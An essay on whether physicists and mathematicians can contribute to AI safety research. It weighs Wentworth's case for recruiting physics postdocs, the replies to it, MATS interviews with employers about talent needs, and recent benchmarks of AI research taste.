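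He expected resistance because most physicists did not think AI risk was important and did not know enough about it to follow the technical arguments. They had also seen people promote research areas based on results that turned out to be wrong, so many papers and a few well-known supporters would not convince them. They might also ask why anyone was recruiting physicists when computer scientists already worked on AI. That is a fair question, but the notes of the conversation do not include an answer.

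Kaplan doubted that ordinary grants would change much, because scientists tend to apply for money for work they would have done anyway, but he guessed that tens or hundreds of millions of dollars could draw them into a chosen area. Jim Simons, founder of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, was offering groups of professors $2.5 million a year for four to seven years to start or revive a subfield, and the professors used it to hire postdocs and run summer schools. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, worth up to $160 million, is nine to sixteen times as large as one of Simons's.

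Physicists did move into AI over the following decade, though probably more for the jobs and salaries than because of any conference. Kaplan helped found Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the company had hired many physicists because they learn fast, and AI laboratories were still hiring mathematicians and physicists in 2026. Amodei's remark is some evidence that physicists can do well in AI, but a company sees only those who applied and passed its interviews, and it can't tell from them whether physics training makes people learn fast or fast learners choose physics. AI companies also hire people to make models more capable, so their hiring is weak evidence of what safety research needs.

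### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), made a more ambitious case for physicists in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He referred readers to earlier writing for a defence of this judgement, and aimed instead to explain how the field had got into this state and what to do about it.

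Wentworth's explanation is mostly a selection effect. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on getting a model to report what it knows even if someone has tampered with the evidence that people see. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere and leaves for AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge. He gets some small results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, the field fills with people who chose easy problems, whether or not solving them helps. Wentworth thinks there is also a psychological cause. Newcomers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to begin, turn back to something easier within seconds and justify the choice afterwards.

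In his experience, physicists often do see a way to begin. He thought the work requires roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. He did not insist on the degree, since he has only a bachelor's himself, but he thought a doctorate in almost any other technical subject, including machine learning, gives less general technical skill. He blamed the shortage of such people on recruitment through the university clubs of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. In his view, these clubs mostly supply ordinary science undergraduates. After trying to train people himself, he came to believe that nothing replaces years of technical study. He therefore wanted to recruit people who had already done those years and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

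His main example was the crowd at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, where people seemed to know how to start on the hard problems. This is weak evidence by his own reasoning. Theorists who got stuck, like Alice, would mostly have left the field before the conference, and those who remained would, like Bob, feel they were making progress. Judging whether a theorem brings anyone closer to safe AI is also at least as hard as judging whether Bob's results do.

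### The replies

One commenter doubted that the hard problems are hard in a way that suits physicists. In the commenter's view, a field without agreed methods needs people who weigh evidence well, invent new concepts and can stay confused for years without results. Einstein took about ten years to go from his first idea to special relativity. Bringing together postdocs from good universities would not select for that patience.

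Wentworth replied that he had named physics postdocs less for their intelligence than for how much applied mathematics they know. He wrote that people usually find an approach to a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they have studied and borrowing the tools that work there. He thought self-taught people could in principle learn most of this from textbooks, though many lose motivation.

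This answer narrows his claim to one about near transfer, like the one about the spring and the circuit, which makes it easier to test. Some of the research on small networks supports it. Someone who didn't know computational mechanics would have been unlikely to predict a fractal inside a transformer. But the narrower claim also implies that physicists should have no special advantage on problems that don't resemble anything they studied, and nobody knows how many of the hard problems are like that. The case for patience also has a weakness, since, as another commenter pointed out, stories about obsessive scientists leave out the obsessive people who got nowhere.

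Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who has run AI safety courses in France, said that something like Wentworth's plan had already failed. About two years earlier, Segerie had looked for recruits mainly on the basis of intellect, approaching International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students at the École normale supérieure in Paris, and had organised a symposium on how to build AI systems that let people correct them. The people who later succeeded in the field were those who cared about the problem, already knew its literature and put their work online, not the top students. Segerie also thought that Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who spent time on safety at OpenAI, mostly applied techniques he already knew and did not help safety much.

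Both tests were small, and neither quite tested Wentworth's proposal. Olympiad medallists are years away from a postdoc's knowledge, as Segerie partly conceded, and another commenter noted that the French groups had never tried to recruit doctoral students. Aaronson is only one person, and he is a computer scientist. Segerie doubted that many skilled physicists would be motivated to do this work, and Kaplan had similarly expected in 2016 that they would be hard to convince of its importance. Segerie also thought that the most useful recent steps, such as companies' published safety policies and demonstrations of models deceiving people, had not needed advanced mathematics.

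Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who later defended ambitious interpretability, disagreed that work on easier problems is wasted. For years, critics said that neural networks merely imitated language and were no step towards real intelligence. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and Kaplan's paper on scaling laws went almost unnoticed at first. Progress on a hard problem can initially be dismissed or overlooked in this way. Gao added that most work in any field is poor, but a few people still do good work.

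Wentworth answered that his complaint was about the popularity of poor work in alignment, where it is the most popular work, rather than the amount of it. To tell a first step from a dead end, he proposed asking whether a result would still be useful once people had solved the rest of the problem and AI systems had changed unforeseeably. He agreed with much of what Gao had said about interpretability, and did not count it among the work he was dismissing. He thought interpretability might plausibly deal with the core problems if given about ten times as long as the world seems to have.

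That is a large concession, because interpretability is where mathematicians and physicists have had most of their success in safety research so far. Their best-known success outside it, the scaling laws, came from studying the loss, which Kaplan's team chose partly because it was easy to measure.

A reader also disputed Wentworth's account of who was already in the field. In a review written more than a year later, the reader said Wentworth had been wrong about several easily checked facts, including the technical background of the people in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. The reader gave no figures, but MATS's description of its admissions fits the complaint. MATS finds it more reliable to pick applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from the beginning, which suggests that its participants are not mostly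 ordinary undergraduates.

The people Wentworth had praised disagreed about the essay. The theorist Vanessa Kosoy liked it, with some reservations about its tone. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was flattered but unhappy to see the conference used to attack everyone else. He considered much of the mainstream work valuable and feared that dismissing it would make theory harder to promote. He also relayed the view of Adam Shai, whose team had found the fractals, that people who disagree with the mainstream should prove their point with an experiment or do the work better themselves, partly because beautiful ideas make it easy to fool oneself.

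One reply to Gietelink Oldenziel defended recruiting more theorists on the grounds that many people already do experiments on existing models, so one more adds little, while one more theorist could add a lot. This is probably a better argument than Wentworth's, because it doesn't depend on physicists thinking better than anyone else or on the mainstream wasting its time. But theory must still have a reasonable chance of producing useful results before it is too late, and Gietelink Oldenziel himself was unsure that it does.

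### What employers wanted in 2024

A few months before Wentworth's essay, employers had given a very different account of what the field lacked. In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorts researchers into three types.

- Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Ethan Perez, who advises newcomers to run experiments overnight, is their main example.
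- Connectors link theory to experiments. They choose what to work on from their own picture of the problem, and sometimes start new lines of research. Paul Christiano, a theorist of alignment, is one.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects.

The types overlap, and experienced people often fit more than one. Demand for them varied by employer:

| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
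|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

In a comment, yams added that many interviewees said they wanted something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. Small organisations usually form around one connector's idea and don't need a second connector. Funders had plenty of talented applicants and would have preferred more proposals on a few established topics and fewer speculative new ones. One interviewee complained that there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

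The physicist Wentworth wants to recruit would be a connector, the type employers wanted least. This doesn't settle who is right, because he thinks employers are working on the wrong problems. The interviews also measure only vacancies. One commenter said that asking organisations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking companies how many chief executives they want. Existing employers' hiring plans can't show the value of someone who would found a new organisation, and yams agreed that the interviews had deliberately left that question aside. A physicist can therefore learn more from the interviews about how to get a job than about which research is worth doing.

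Nearly every role at a large AI company required strong software skills, and even professional developers could struggle at first with a codebase as large as these companies have. Someone good at experiments in another field might need six months or more to become a useful iterator. Becoming a connector took much longer, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by debating it with others in the field, who have little time. Conversations over several weeks were the best available way to identify a good connector, though an imperfect one.

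The ex-physicists around MATS often repeat Paul Dirac's remark about a period when second-rate physicists could do first-rate work. yams thought it described AI safety in 2024, a young field with many routine experiments still to do. If so, a physicist could contribute a lot without deep theory.

### The interviews of late 2025

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025, including a few who worked on policy. Employers still preferred iterators, but their most pressing shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. An organisation that can't spare anyone to train newcomers hires only those who need little help, even if it has the money to hire more people.

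Employers most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a safety researcher whose judgement they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors routinely praise their students. A physicist with an excellent reputation in physics therefore starts with almost no evidence that these employers can use.

Interviewees named two main gaps in candidates' skills, and mathematicians and physicists are likely to have both. This is an inference from how mathematicians and physicists work, because neither set of interviews compared candidates by degree subject.

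The programming gap is mostly in production code, the shared software that a company depends on. Candidates need to navigate a large codebase, work with other teams, and judge when quick code is enough and when it has to last. A pure mathematician may never have done any of this. A theoretical physicist has often written code, but mainly for one person to run. Physicists who have worked on big simulations or particle detectors are better prepared, because many people on those projects share the same software. At the leading companies, this skill matters most for engineers who put safety measures into products. The companies fill those jobs largely from their own staff, so research jobs are a more realistic target.

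The other gap is research taste, which the interviewees considered perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach. A postdoc has spent years choosing problems and judging results, so they should be better than a recent graduate at working without supervision. But much of that judgement is specific to a field. A theorist who is used to spending a year on one calculation has to learn which ideas are worth an afternoon's work, and the pivot penalty suggests that experienced scientists often choose problems less well when they change fields.

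AI agents have changed the value of both skills. Some teams told MATS that their work had changed completely in three years, and that agents now built whole features by themselves. Senior engineers got much more out of the agents than juniors, because they noticed when the agents' code was badly designed. Juniors tended to accept badly designed code, which someone had to rewrite later. A physicist who leaves all the coding to an agent could easily make the same mistake.

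Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. They also expected that, within two to five years, they would need fewer junior people to carry out other people's plans. If they are right, demand will shift towards the sort of person Wentworth wants. Such forecasts are uncertain, though. The 2024 interviewees had not agreed about future needs, and when a reader asked how well the earlier report had held up, MATS said it hadn't formally checked but the report's general direction seemed right. Organisations may also say they will want original thinkers and then hire more of the people they already know how to use.

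### How much to prepare, and where to start

In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo writes that physicists and mathematicians entering the field waste time trying to master the theory of deep learning first, because they assume its foundations are as deep as those of their own subjects. He says that deep learning is much shallower than they think. First-year university mathematics is enough to begin research, and people can learn the rest as they need it. Programming skill matters much more. For practice, Ngo recommends Neel Nanda's guide to interpretability and replicating experiments from published papers, since replication teaches people to find bugs and interpret results.

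Ngo and Wentworth disagree less than the gap between first-year mathematics and a physics postdoc suggests, because they are mostly describing different jobs. Ngo was advising people who would do experiments. For alignment theory, Ngo also thought success requires exceptional mathematical ability, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and good philosophical judgement. Ngo was not optimistic about any particular theory but thought even partial success could matter a great deal. Their main disagreement is over which theories deserve the effort, and Ngo listed Wentworth's research programme among those that newcomers overrate.

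They also differ on how a newcomer should begin. A doctoral student in field theory wrote under Wentworth's essay that they wanted to help but had no ideas for a project, and feared that MATS would lead them to work on easy problems rather than important ones. One answer was to think about the problem from scratch with other physicists, and to limit the existing field's influence at first. Ngo would advise finding the best mentor available, starting to experiment, and treating conceptual ideas as useless until they lead to code or a proof. For most people Ngo's route is safer, since an experiment can show within days that an idea is wrong. The student's worry is still reasonable, because a mentor's project is usually one the mentor already believes in, and working on it would teach the student little about whether physics offers a different approach.

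MATS is probably the most direct route into a job. In 2024, participants spent its ten-week research phase on a project with a mentor. This provides the kind of recommendation that employers trust, although some employers told MATS in 2025 that three months is too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who only does well under close supervision. Some suggested four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them try out four or five times as many people.

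Meetings such as ILIAD are closer to what Kaplan had in mind in 2016. The same is true of Mathematical Science of AI Safety, a programme that ran in Sydney for nearly six weeks from November 2025. Daniel Murfet, a co-founder of Timaeus, organised it with Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson. According to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* (2025), many mathematicians want to contribute but don't see a clear way in, and one of the programme's main aims was to work out which questions they should take up. Kaplan had expected it to be hard to make physicists care, but by 2025 many mathematicians evidently did, and they needed problems, mentors and jobs.

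The Sydney talks were mostly about theory. Kosoy gave seven, on subjects such as learning when every available hypothesis is wrong, and other talks covered singular learning theory and idealised models of intelligence. But Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, also spoke, as did researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the policy organisation RAND, and one talk was on the mathematics of evaluations. A mathematician could learn there which open problems might suit them and meet people working on those problems. They would still have to learn elsewhere how to run experiments on a large model, which the interviews suggest most employers would ask about first.

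### What mathematics is worth when AI can prove theorems

Wentworth's argument depends on physicists knowing a lot of applied mathematics. Language models can now supply far more of it than any postdoc, and in 2026 AI systems solved a series of very hard open problems in mathematics. Knowing many theorems and being able to prove new ones are therefore probably the parts of this training losing value fastest. In 2023, the connection between group multiplication in networks and representation theory came out of a conversation at a party. Today a researcher could describe the pattern to a model and ask which branch of mathematics it resembles.

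Deciding what to prove, and whether a proof applies to a real network, is harder to automate. In the dispute over group multiplication, a correct theorem did not settle which method the networks used. If proofs become easy to produce, researchers will have many more correct theorems about idealised networks, and someone will have to find out which hold for real ones. Software can confirm that a proof follows from its assumptions, but not that a formal definition of "honest" captures what people care about. Mathematicians have practice finding cases that a definition fails to cover, and physicists have practice estimating how far an idealised model is from the real system. Both skills will probably still be useful for a while.

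AI is getting better at the experimental side too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems of the kind that AI companies work on. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. A model that matches the expert's score with half as much computing counts as having twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the expert's taste, so it would need about 100 hours of computing where the best expert needed 230.

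The efficiency of the best models on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models go from matching the experts to being 2.3 times as efficient in about three and a half months, so they overtook people only recently. This weakens the hope that physicists will keep an advantage because they are good at designing experiments. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, all of which came from AI research. *TasteVal* doesn't test whether a model can find a problem worth working on, which is the part of research taste that a connector most needs.

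Models do less well when they have to judge or choose ideas. In August 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, with experienced researchers' preferences between the two proposals in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. The standard error is about five points, so the model was clearly behind people and only just better than chance. Its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, which suggests that the gap may not last.

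The experts agreed less than the 77 per cent figure suggests. At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose after the experts discussed the proposals and Anthropic kept only the judgements they felt confident about. If experienced safety researchers disagree this much about which experiments are worth doing, an employer can hardly tell from a short interview whether a physicist has good taste. The disagreement also makes it hard to say how far AI lags behind people at choosing experiments.

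Studies in other fields suggest the same thing. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared these with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but were far behind on specific approaches. The test is partly unfair to the models because it counts an excellent idea that nobody else had as a miss. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

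So the organisations that expect to want more connectors may be right for the next year or two, but they could easily be wrong after that. A model that is barely better than chance at judging proposals today might be better than most researchers by the time a new doctoral student finishes the first year of coursework. A physics doctorate is therefore hard to recommend as preparation for AI safety, because it takes about five years, which is as far ahead as any of MATS's interviewees were willing to look. People who already have a physics doctorate face a much easier decision, because they can repeat a published interpretability experiment in a few weeks and see whether anything they know helps.
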